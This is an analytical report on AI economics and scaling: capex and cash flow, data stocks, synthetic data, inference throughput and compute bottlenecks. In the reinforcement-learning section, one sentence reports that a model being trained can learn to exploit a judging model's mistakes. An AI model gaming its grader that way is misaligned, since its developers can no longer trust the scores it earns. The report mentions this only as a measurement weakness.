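Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. That was almost 40% of total growth, so the economy grew by about 2.5%. If the one point includes imported equipment, US production contributed less.

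Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet's breakdown of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026, which was about 65% servers and networking equipment and 35% data centres. The table assumes that all AI investment is split this way and that the data centres themselves are entirely American.

| Share of servers and networking that is imported | Contribution to growth after subtracting imports (percentage points) | Share of 2.5% growth |
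|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 40% |
| Half | 0.68 | 27% |
| All | 0.35 | 14% |

The gross and net figures can both be correct. The gross figure measures how much of the growth in American spending went to AI, and the net figure measures how much of the growth in American production came from it. Subtracting the full price of imports can remove too much, because American companies design many of the chips inside these servers and earn money for them from foreign manufacturers. Neither figure shows how fast the economy would have grown without AI, since the workers and savings used for AI might have gone into something else.

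Growth also depends on the yearly change in investment. If AI investment reached $1 trillion in 2027 and stayed there, its direct contribution to growth in 2028 would be zero. American GDP is roughly $30 trillion, so AI investment has to rise by about $300 billion every year to add one percentage point to growth before subtracting imports. If all the servers are imported, it has to rise by about $860 billion a year to add one point of domestic production. A scenario in which data centre construction adds two points a year until 2030 requires capex to rise very steeply, and the analyst can compare that path with the cash flow table.

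### When spending returns as revenue

The identity for a single company can make its finances look stronger if the company funds its own customers. Suppose a cloud provider buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends the money on renting the provider's computers. The provider's revenue rises by $10 billion and, ignoring running costs, so does its operating cash flow. The share purchase, which appears under other investments, offsets this increase, so the provider has as much cash as before. But its free cash flow rises by $10 billion because that measure leaves out share purchases.

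Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing. In the third quarter of 2025 it recorded $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investments, which raised its profit without bringing in cash. Alphabet's free cash flow was $4.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and subtracting its $20.4 billion of net purchases of private stakes gives −$16.1 billion. Its filing doesn't show how much of the $20.4 billion went to Google Cloud customers, so the correction is between zero and the full amount.

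An analyst can avoid the problem by treating the AI developers and their suppliers as one combined company. Payments between them cancel out, leaving final customers, outside lenders and outside shareholders as the sources of money. In Patel's estimate for Anthropic, customers' payments more than cover the computing needed to serve them, so serving customers doesn't depend on circular money. The estimate leaves out research and training, which Anthropic has to fund from the remaining third of its revenue or from investors.

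Evidence of demand needs the same care. Wang and Chen cite Nvidia's $75.2 billion of data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2026 among the facts that complicate claims of a mere fantasy. Much of that revenue is capital spending by the companies whose budgets are in question, so it shows that they are buying chips but not that the chips will pay for themselves.

Supplier financing also makes companies' fortunes move together. According to Patel, suppliers refused for about four months to sign computing deals with OpenAI because they doubted it had the money, and the shares of Oracle and CoreWeave, which had already signed such deals, fell sharply. Suppliers became willing again after OpenAI announced that it had raised $110 billion, although the physical limits on chips and power had not changed.

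### Two early spending ceilings

Researchers have used budgets to predict a slowdown in AI before. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold a year. Ryan Carey's essay *Interpreting AI compute trends*, published that year by the research group AI Impacts, estimated how long anyone could pay for this growth. The price of computing was falling only tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising about tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that pace, the cost would rise from $10 million to $200 billion in five or six years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, until sometime between about 2022 and 2028.

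In *AI and Compute*, a 2022 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extended the same trend and found that before the end of the decade a single training run would cost more than US GDP. They expected growth to slow soon because of cost, the supply of chips and the difficulty of running very large computations, and they thought progress would have to rely more on better algorithms.

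Both papers were right that the trend could not continue. Training compute has since grown more slowly, at four- to fivefold a year. But the slowdown came long before any training run cost $200 billion, so the ceiling did not cause it. The papers' arithmetic also gave little indication of how far total spending could rise. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, more than Carey's figure for a single experiment, and Anthropic's yearly compute spending has grown about 90-fold from $433 million in 2023.

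A company's total spending differs from the cost of one run. If a run lasts 100 days and the machine lasts five years, the run accounts for about 5% of the machine's price. Each such run would therefore account for about $11 billion of the price of the $200 billion supercomputer that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects for 2030. Anyone who applies a spending ceiling should state whether it limits the price of the machine or the cost of using it, because here the two differ by a factor of 18.

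### Whether the spending can last

The revenue data centres must earn depends on how long they last. Alphabet expects servers and networking equipment to last six years and data centres between 7 and 40. Suppose the data centres last 20 years, investors want a return of 10% a year, and spending splits 65 to 35 between equipment and data centres, as at Alphabet. Then each $1 trillion of capex has to bring in about $190 billion a year after running costs. On the slower path, the four companies spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, so by the end of 2030 they need about $1.1 trillion a year after running costs. AWS and Google Cloud together now take in roughly $310 billion a year before running costs, though the companies also use the chips to earn money from advertising and other products.

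Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says "We can fund this plan", and AWS's figures partly support him. AWS's sales grew 39% in the last year to an annual rate of $184 billion, and Jassy expects growth above 40% in both 2027 and 2028. That would add about $74 billion of revenue in the first year. At AWS's present operating margin of 39%, the extra profit would be about $28 billion, or 14% of the $204 billion that AWS is spending on capex at its current rate. This is an adequate return before tax, if the growth arrives and the margin holds. Contracts already cover some of the growth, since AWS has an order backlog of $578 billion (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Google Cloud's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and its backlog was $514 billion in June. Epoch AI also finds that demand for AI output is growing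 faster than the capacity to supply it.

But the margin will come under pressure, because companies spread the cost of equipment over its life and most of the recent spending has barely begun to appear in expenses. Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation in the third quarter, or about $34 billion a year. If it spent $205 billion every year for six years, yearly depreciation would rise to about $155 billion on the assumptions above. That increase of roughly $120 billion equals three quarters of Alphabet's current operating income. Google Cloud's yearly revenue grew by about $60 billion over the past twelve months. Two more years of the same growth would add enough revenue to match the extra depreciation, but not enough profit.

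The backlogs are also concentrated. Patel says OpenAI and Anthropic are the largest customers of all these companies, so the value of the contracts depends on the two developers' ability to earn or raise the money.

The main dispute is over how long the equipment stays useful. The investor Michael Burry has argued that AI chips last three years or less because better chips make them obsolete. If servers last three years, each $1 trillion of capex needs about $300 billion a year instead of $190 billion. Patel disagrees, citing prices. AI laboratories have recently agreed to pay up to $2.40 an hour for two to three more years of H100s that cost $1.40 an hour to own, because better software lets each chip do more valuable work.

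Patel himself says, however, that this depends on scarcity. If buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, an H100 would be worth about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Burry's case therefore gets stronger if chip makers succeed in expanding, and a scenario with abundant chips in 2030 should not also assume that old ones keep their value.

Past investment booms give weak support to both sides. AI contributed more to American growth in 2025 than information technology did at the height of the dot-com boom. The internet became as important as its promoters had expected, but many internet companies of the late 1990s never earned enough to justify their share prices. Wang and Chen also list railways, electricity and telecommunications among the technologies that attracted too much money early on, but warn that AI differs from each of them. They cite research showing that industries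 are more likely to crash after their share prices rise very fast, though their average returns are not necessarily lower. From this and other evidence, they conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts, such as speculative data-centre projects and AI applications with thin profits.

Investors are already reacting to the cash figures. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's shares fell 7% after its October results and that Alphabet's had dropped sharply earlier that day. Both companies nevertheless told investors to expect higher capex in 2027, and Alphabet has signed many of the contracts for that spending. In its investor presentation, Alphabet (2026) lists operating cash flow, debt and new shares as its sources of funds. A scenario that needs around $1 trillion of capex in 2027 is therefore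 close to what the companies have planned and can finance. They have announced no budgets for 2029 and 2030, when spending will depend on how much customers pay for AI in 2027 and 2028.

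## Testing a scenario against data stocks

The trillion dollars or so that companies expect to spend in 2027 will buy chips and buildings, but a training run also needs text. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, would end in its present form because "we have but one internet". The Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026) quotes him in the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* and argues that developers can get around this limit. Testing either view requires an estimate of how much text a run of a given size uses.

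### From computation to tokens

Language models read text as tokens (words or word fragments), which average about 0.8 words each in English.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it reads. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain the most widely used one, the Chinchilla law of 2022, in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*:

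error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large the run, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the error added when the model is too small, and the third is the error added when there is too little text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

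Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the computation is C = 6 × N × D. For a fixed C, the error is lowest at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Replacing N with D / 20 gives

D = √(20 × C / 6)

A run of C = 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP needs √(20C / 6) ≈ √(1.7 × 10²⁹) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁴ tokens, or 410 trillion. Because the requirement grows with the square root of C, quadrupling the computation only doubles the text needed.

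The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is the weakest input. Developers often train a smaller model on much more text, which is called overtraining, because small models are cheaper to run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, says it trained its V4-Pro model on more than 32 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. That is about 650 tokens per active parameter. For the same training compute, the formula with 20 would have given less than 6 trillion tokens.

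| Training run | Computation (FLOP) | Trillions of tokens, at 20 per parameter | Trillions of tokens, at 650 per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9 × 10²⁴ | 6 | 32 |
| A recent leading model | 10²⁶ | 18 | 100 |
| The worked example | 5 × 10²⁸ | 410 | 2,300 |
| The run Epoch AI judged feasible by 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 820 | 4,700 |

### The 2022 forecast and its revision

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared such requirements with all the text that people have made public. They revised the paper in 2024, and the new version estimates the stock as follows:

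1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.
3. A token takes about 4 bytes. Multiplying the central values gives 440 trillion tokens. With a range for each input, the median is 510 trillion and the 95% interval runs from 130 to 2,100 trillion.
4. Developers can use between 10% and 40% of this text without making their models much worse.
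5. A model can read the same text several times, which is worth three to five times as much text read once.

Keeping a fifth of the text and counting it three times gives about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, has the same central estimate, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years of that growth would bring them to 330 trillion, so they would catch up with the data stock in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for this, and expected the date to come about a year earlier if developers overtrained their models fivefold.

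The first version put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and projected that developers would use all of it by 2024. It assumed that good text was an even mix of web pages and edited sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than edited sources, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models improve when trained on the same text more than once raised it another two to five times. Like early estimates of recoverable oil, the 2022 figure depended on the methods of its time. The estimated stock grew 30-fold, but the projected date for using it up became only four years later because demand was growing so fast.

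Growth in demand then slowed. Tramel's *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* (2026) lists 15.6 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, the largest figure in the table. If the old trend had continued, the largest run of 2026 would have used nearly 60 trillion. The leading American laboratories don't publish their figures, so a larger run may exist. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in pretraining to a shortage of chips and to more efficient ways of turning computation into performance. If runs began growing 2.4-fold a year again now, starting from 40 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion early in 2029.

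### What copying changes

Many developers can train on the same web page without using it up, whereas a wafer can go into only one company's chips and a power station can sell each gigawatt-hour only once. An analyst should therefore compare the stock of text with the largest single training run, rather than add up the tokens that different companies need, as one must with chips. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the paper, compared the use of public text to a "literal gold rush" that drains a natural resource, according to Fortune (2024), but that comparison is misleading in this respect because training doesn't deplete the text.

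Copying a text doesn't add information, however, so the limit is on new information and on quality. *It's All Training* (2026), a study led by the AI company Pleias, cites an experiment in which mixing one part useful text with seven parts junk cut a model's capacity to store useful facts by a factor of 20.

The stock of text grows slowly compared with demand. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web grows by at most 10% a year. Social media platforms and messaging services each hold around a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion) that search engines can't reach. Using all of this text would delay running out of data by only a year and a half, would violate users' privacy, and would require competing companies to cooperate. Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a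 year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is comparable to one year of capital spending by the largest cloud companies, so this limit is mostly financial.

### Reading the same text again

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models on repeated text and measured how much fresh text would have produced the same error. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300.

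Beyond some point, repetition makes the model worse, because it starts to memorise particular passages. Lovelace and colleagues represent this with an extra term in the scaling law:

penalty = P × (number of extra passes) × N / U

U is the number of unique tokens and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with model size, so a developer with a fixed collection of text can't keep improving results by adding computation. With 1 billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fit gives the lowest error for a model of 297 million parameters trained on 5.6 passes through the text. A larger model or more passes would raise the error.

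Applying the same proportions to the roughly 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web gives a model of 30 trillion parameters and a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP, half of what Epoch AI judged feasible by 2030. This estimate is only a rough guide because it extrapolates the fit across a 100,000-fold increase in size. Better training settings would also change the estimate. Lovelace and colleagues cut the penalty by about 70% by strengthening weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameter values.

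Other evidence suggests a lower ceiling. In a mixture-of-experts model, each part trains on only a fraction of the text, and Tramel reports that repeated text hurts these models more than others after about two passes. Most leading models now have this design, so the multiplier of three to five in the 2024 estimate may be too high for them. With two passes, the estimate falls from 300 trillion to 200 trillion.

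*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that in fine-tuning, a later stage of training, repeating a small set of long worked solutions could beat adding new ones, even when more were available.

### Images and video

Villalobos and colleagues count one image, or one second of video, as 30 tokens, and so estimate that the web holds 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. Adding these to text would make the raw stock about four times as large. Epoch AI's later *AI in 2030* suggests a tenfold increase or more. The estimates can differ this much because the number of tokens per image or second of video is a convention. If the software splits each second of video into 300 tokens instead of 30, the same video counts as ten times as many tokens.

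Developers train on such data at scale. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) quotes a report by the Chinese developer Moonshot that it trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens. But nobody has established how many video tokens teach a model as much as one text token, and the number probably differs between tasks such as describing a scene and proving a theorem. An analyst who adds video tokens to the stock without adjusting for this assumes that each one teaches a model as much as a text token.

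### Text that models write

Models can produce text far faster than people. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, by early 2024. The best-known objection to training on this text is model collapse. When each generation of a model trains only on the previous generation's output, rare facts and unusual phrasings disappear and the output becomes uniform. Tramel points out that developers don't train this way, and that mixing in human text prevents collapse.

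Rephrasing, in which a small model rewrites existing web pages in other styles, is the method that has worked best at large scale. In a set of experiments with more than 1,000 models that Tramel describes, a mix of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text made training five to ten times faster. Model-written text alone did no better than ordinary web text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token mix with over 8 trillion model-written tokens, of which 6.5 trillion were rephrased web pages. Rephrased text should be counted in the data balance as a better kind of repetition, because its facts still come from the original pages.

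*It's All Training* went further and used only model-written text. Other models turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles, about 80 million tokens, into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A 600-million-parameter model trained on the result beat an otherwise identical model trained on about 17 passes through English Wikipedia by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. It came within 5 points of Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen3, which had trained on far more tokens, but did much worse on questions that need broad knowledge of the web. The 80 million figure also understates how much data the method depends on, because one of the helper models, Google's Gemma 3, had trained on 12 trillion tokens.

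Tramel estimates that generating 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model adds about 15% to the cost of training an 8-billion-parameter model on a 6.3-trillion-token mix. Making up for a shortage of text therefore takes modestly more chips and power, at least where rephrasing existing text is good enough.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs even less human text. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. People supply the problems and a way to check the answers, and the model writes the rest. Epoch AI reports an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model used tens of millions of human tokens and generated trillions, around 100,000 times as many.

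This works best in mathematics and programming, where checking is easy and reliable. For its V4 models, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, then taught one model to imitate them all (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Other models scored the specialists' work during reinforcement learning. Such a score is weaker evidence than a passed software test, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the judging model's mistakes.

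Reinforcement learning has not replaced pretraining text so far. DeepSeek more than doubled its pretraining tokens between V3 (14.8 trillion) and V4. Tramel cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies patterns a model learned in pretraining. If so, generated tokens can improve skills a model already has but won't supply facts it never read.

### Which scenarios a data ceiling can reject

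A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 needs 820 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. That exceeds the central estimate of 300 trillion for public text but falls within its range. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be available by then. Developers could build a larger model and use less text than that ratio recommends. Epoch AI calculates that this could deliver the equivalent of up to 100 times more computation before the gains stop. The calculation uses the Chinchilla law, in which a larger model never does worse, so it is too optimistic when text is repeated many times in training.

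The same run at DeepSeek's ratio needs 4,700 trillion tokens, more than the 3,100 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the whole web, including the parts search engines can't reach. A scenario that combines a 2030 pretraining run of this size with models as small and cheap to run as today's therefore can't rely on human text alone, and has to specify how much of its data will come from video or from other models. The conflict disappears if the scenario drops the small models or assigns much of the computation to reinforcement learning. So no current scenario for general AI progress to 2030 fails because of data alone, and estimates of when data will run out are poor evidence for a slowdown.

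A data ceiling can still be decisive in particular fields. According to Lovelace and colleagues, developers have the computing power to use far more data than exists in mathematics, code and languages with little written text. Tasks whose answers a program can check relieve the shortage in mathematics and code, but no program can verify that a sentence in a little-written language sounds natural. Medical and legal records are also scarce, according to Tramel. Epoch AI says specialist data become crucial when knowledge from other fields doesn't carry over and collecting the data takes special skills or equipment. Both conditions applied to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which depended on databases of structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment.

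Slow feedback sets a firmer limit, because the data don't exist until time has passed. According to Epoch AI, any drug approved through clinical trials by 2030 is already in development. Suppose a scenario has AI systems improving by 2030 by learning how long patients live on drugs the systems designed in 2027. Five-year survival figures for those patients cannot exist before 2032, however many chips the developer owns. The scenario would need an earlier measurement that reliably predicts survival, such as change in tumour size, and the scenario's author would have to show that one exists for that disease.

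## Efficiency gains that physical balances leave out

The ceilings on chips, power, money and text limit the inputs to AI systems. But developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, so a forecaster can estimate every ceiling correctly and still badly underestimate how capable AI systems will become.

### Effective compute

Forecasters combine hardware and software in one quantity, effective compute:

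effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

Physical compute is the number of FLOP that a training run performs. Software efficiency is the number of FLOP that a base year's methods would need for a given result, divided by the number that present methods need. If a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and would have taken 10²⁷ with 2023 methods, its software efficiency relative to 2023 is 10 and its effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP. The equation "effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency" is an accounting identity, because it defines software efficiency as whatever makes the two sides equal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes it with "compute multipliers", Anthropic's name for improvements in algorithms and model design.

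Forecasting with the identity requires a growth rate for software efficiency. The reference site Longterm Wiki quotes a pre-2026 estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Suppose Epoch AI's ceiling for 2030, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, turns out to be exactly right. At the 8-month rate, software efficiency would double six times in the four years to the end of 2030, so the run would be equivalent to 1.3 × 10³¹ FLOP with 2026 methods, or 64 times as much. The ends of the interval give factors of 11 and about 780. If the true rate is within that interval, a forecaster who left out software would be wrong by a factor of at least 11, even with perfect knowledge of chips and power.

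### How well anyone knows the software term

Those factors differ 70-fold, and the interval may still be too narrow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that such estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. Most of the gain may come from better training data, and much of the rest may come from a few changes that save more computation in larger runs.

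If some methods pay off only in very large runs, physical compute and software efficiency are not independent terms in the identity, because growth in physical compute also raises software efficiency. A scenario in which chip supply stalls in 2028 should then also include slower software progress from that date.

The cost of running a finished model has fallen faster. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. These figures also reflect cheaper chips and changes in providers' profit margins, so an analyst can't use them directly as the software efficiency term in the identity.

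### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could generate if they did nothing else. The 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot with a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for each token.

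A model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for every token. Then it writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the parameters and the stored results from memory again. The chips can do arithmetic for one group of requests while they fetch data for another, so the slower of the two activities sets the time:

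time = max(arithmetic time, memory time)

For a rack of 72 chips that serves B users at once, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, the times in milliseconds are roughly:

arithmetic time = 1.5 × B

memory time = 869 + 0.5 × B

The 869 is the time, in milliseconds, that the rack spends fetching the model's parameters. They take up 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so fetching them once takes 0.87 milliseconds. The rack fetches them once for the prompts and 1,000 times for the answers, however many users share those fetches. The 0.5 × B covers the stored results, which grow with each user.

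With 100 users, memory access takes 919 milliseconds and arithmetic takes 150, so the processors are idle more than 80% of the time and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, both take 1.3 seconds and the rack produces 667,000 tokens a second. Adding more users after that doesn't raise output, because arithmetic then takes longer than memory access. A balance that counts only FLOP would give the rack the same capacity in both cases.

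Epoch AI's fuller version of this calculation gives 36 billion tokens a second for all the Blackwell chips. Epoch AI then compared its formulas with 111 measured runs, from a public SemiAnalysis collection, of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture. The formulas overestimated speed fivefold on average, though by less in the fastest runs. Epoch AI fitted three corrections to the measurements: chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and every token takes an extra 5 milliseconds. The memory figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time spent exchanging data between chips. The corrections cut the estimated output of a rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The fastest test runs used much less than a full rack, so the corrected figure is still an extrapolation.

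| Prompt and answer (tokens) | Typical use | Output of all Blackwell chips (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | Coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | Agents in long sessions | 500 million |

The same chips produce 40 times as much text in the first case as in the last. A model compares each token with the ones before it, so for long prompts the arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length.

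These figures give a new power estimate for the scenario of a billion AI workers, which seemed to need 575 gigawatts. At 12 million tokens each per workday, the workers would process 95 billion tokens a second, averaged over the year. The model reads most of these. If requests look like those of coding agents, with 25 tokens read for every one written, the workers would write 3.7 billion tokens a second, which is less than the Blackwell chips of 2025 could supply. With the longest prompts, they would write 0.74 billion, about one and a half times what the chips could supply at that prompt length. Those chips needed at most about 12 gigawatts, 40% of the 30 gigawatts for all AI chips, so the scenario would take roughly 7 to 18 gigawatts.

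That is 30 to 80 times less than the estimate based on prices. The true figure is probably between the two. The token counts came from Opus 4.7, and Kimi K2.6 might need more attempts to do the same work or fail at it. The calculation also assumes that the chips run at full load all year. At the 20% utilisation that Smith and colleagues assume for inference, operators would need five times as many chips. Both estimates have the same power ceiling and differ only in how much work a gigawatt can do.

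### When demand grows faster than supply

Epoch AI projects that the arithmetic capacity of the world's chips will grow 3.4-fold a year and their memory speed 4.1-fold. Arithmetic capacity grows more slowly, so it limits token supply in the long run, and Epoch AI projects that supply will also grow 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and request length.

Demand is harder to measure. Google said it processed 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both counts appear to include tokens read as well as written, and both had grown about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI also estimated demand by starting from heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per employee per day, and some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on AI. If every software engineer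 who uses AI daily did so at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

With demand growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples every year. Demand of 4 billion would overtake the 6 billion available to coding agents in less than five months. Demand of 200 million would take more than four years to catch up with the supply for short requests, which starts at 20 billion. The date when demand overtakes supply therefore depends heavily on the starting figures, although for the longest prompts the high estimate of demand is already eight times the supply.

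Demand and supply can't follow these trends for long, because providers can't sell tokens that their chips don't produce. The tenfold growth at Google and across the industry is in tokens that providers processed, so supply kept up. If capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, the other factor of 2.9 must have come from using idle chips, smaller models or better software. Epoch AI expects a narrower shortage, in which customers will want more tokens from the largest models at present prices than the chips can supply.

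The forecaster has to name what adjusts, as with Godley's private borrowing. Epoch AI expects providers to raise the price of the largest models, everyday users to move to smaller ones, and companies to work harder to serve models efficiently. Anthropic has already cut usage limits at busy hours and rewarded customers for working at other times. Prices can change within weeks, while new chip factories take years, so price and model size will probably adjust the most at first. Token use could still grow tenfold a year for three more years. Chips would supply a factor of 39 of that thousandfold growth, leaving a factor of about 25 for efficiency and smaller models, and the cost of a given level of performance has fallen at least ninefold in a single year.

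### Agents gained more than FLOP counts show

Measurements later in 2026 showed that FLOP can also understate what the hardware itself contributes. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a study for Epoch AI, Li finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

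The 4.6 figure combines chip sales with an index introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). The index rates chips on memory and the links between chips, as well as on FLOP per second. Agents depend heavily on memory and these links. According to SemiAnalysis, long conversations fill the high-bandwidth memory with stored results, and operators have to move some of those results to ordinary memory and disks.

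This gain appears to come mostly from better-balanced hardware, so an analyst could include it in a physical balance by counting memory alongside FLOP. Three more years at these rates would raise agent capacity 97-fold and computing power 18-fold, but the shortage of high-bandwidth memory may keep chip makers from adding much more memory per FLOP. Even 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity is less than half the tenfold growth in tokens processed.

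### Whether compute limits AI research

Software efficiency improves through research, which needs labour and experiments, and experiments need chips. AI systems already do part of the labour. If they came to supply almost unlimited labour while the number of chips stayed the same, the speed of progress would depend on how well extra labour could substitute for more experiments.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since a thousand extra left shoes don't make one more pair. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity because either can replace the other. If the elasticity between labour and compute is below 1, adding labour with compute fixed helps less and less, and progress approaches a maximum speed. At 1 or above, there is no maximum.

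The usual formula for this is

pace = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where every quantity equals 1 today and the elasticity is 1 / (1 − ρ). If ρ is negative and labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero and the pace approaches 2^(−1/ρ). The last column of the table follows from the same formula.

| Elasticity | ρ | Maximum speed of software progress with compute fixed | Labour needed for three times the present speed |
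|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times the present speed | Impossible |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times | 22 times as much |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times | 12 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 0 | No maximum | 9 times |

Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue that compute would stop a rapid acceleration. The economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research had a similar elasticity, software progress on the same chips could never be more than about six times faster than it is now. Ideas also get harder to find, so progress would slow again as it neared that speed. Epoch AI concluded that the acceleration would end after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, but acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research.

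Ege Erdil, a co-author of Ho's study of chip efficiency, remains a sceptic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the chip analyst Dylan Patel) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's opponent in the debate, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

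Tom Davidson answers the economic argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first objects to applying economists' estimates of the elasticity to AI research. Those estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI might supply smarter and faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their work in days.

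Davidson also argues that experiments are the scarce input, and that better algorithms let a laboratory run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that efficiency doesn't increase their number. Davidson responds that the number of these experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithms kept improving. This is his best evidence, though estimates of software progress are so uncertain that a moderate slowdown could have gone unnoticed.

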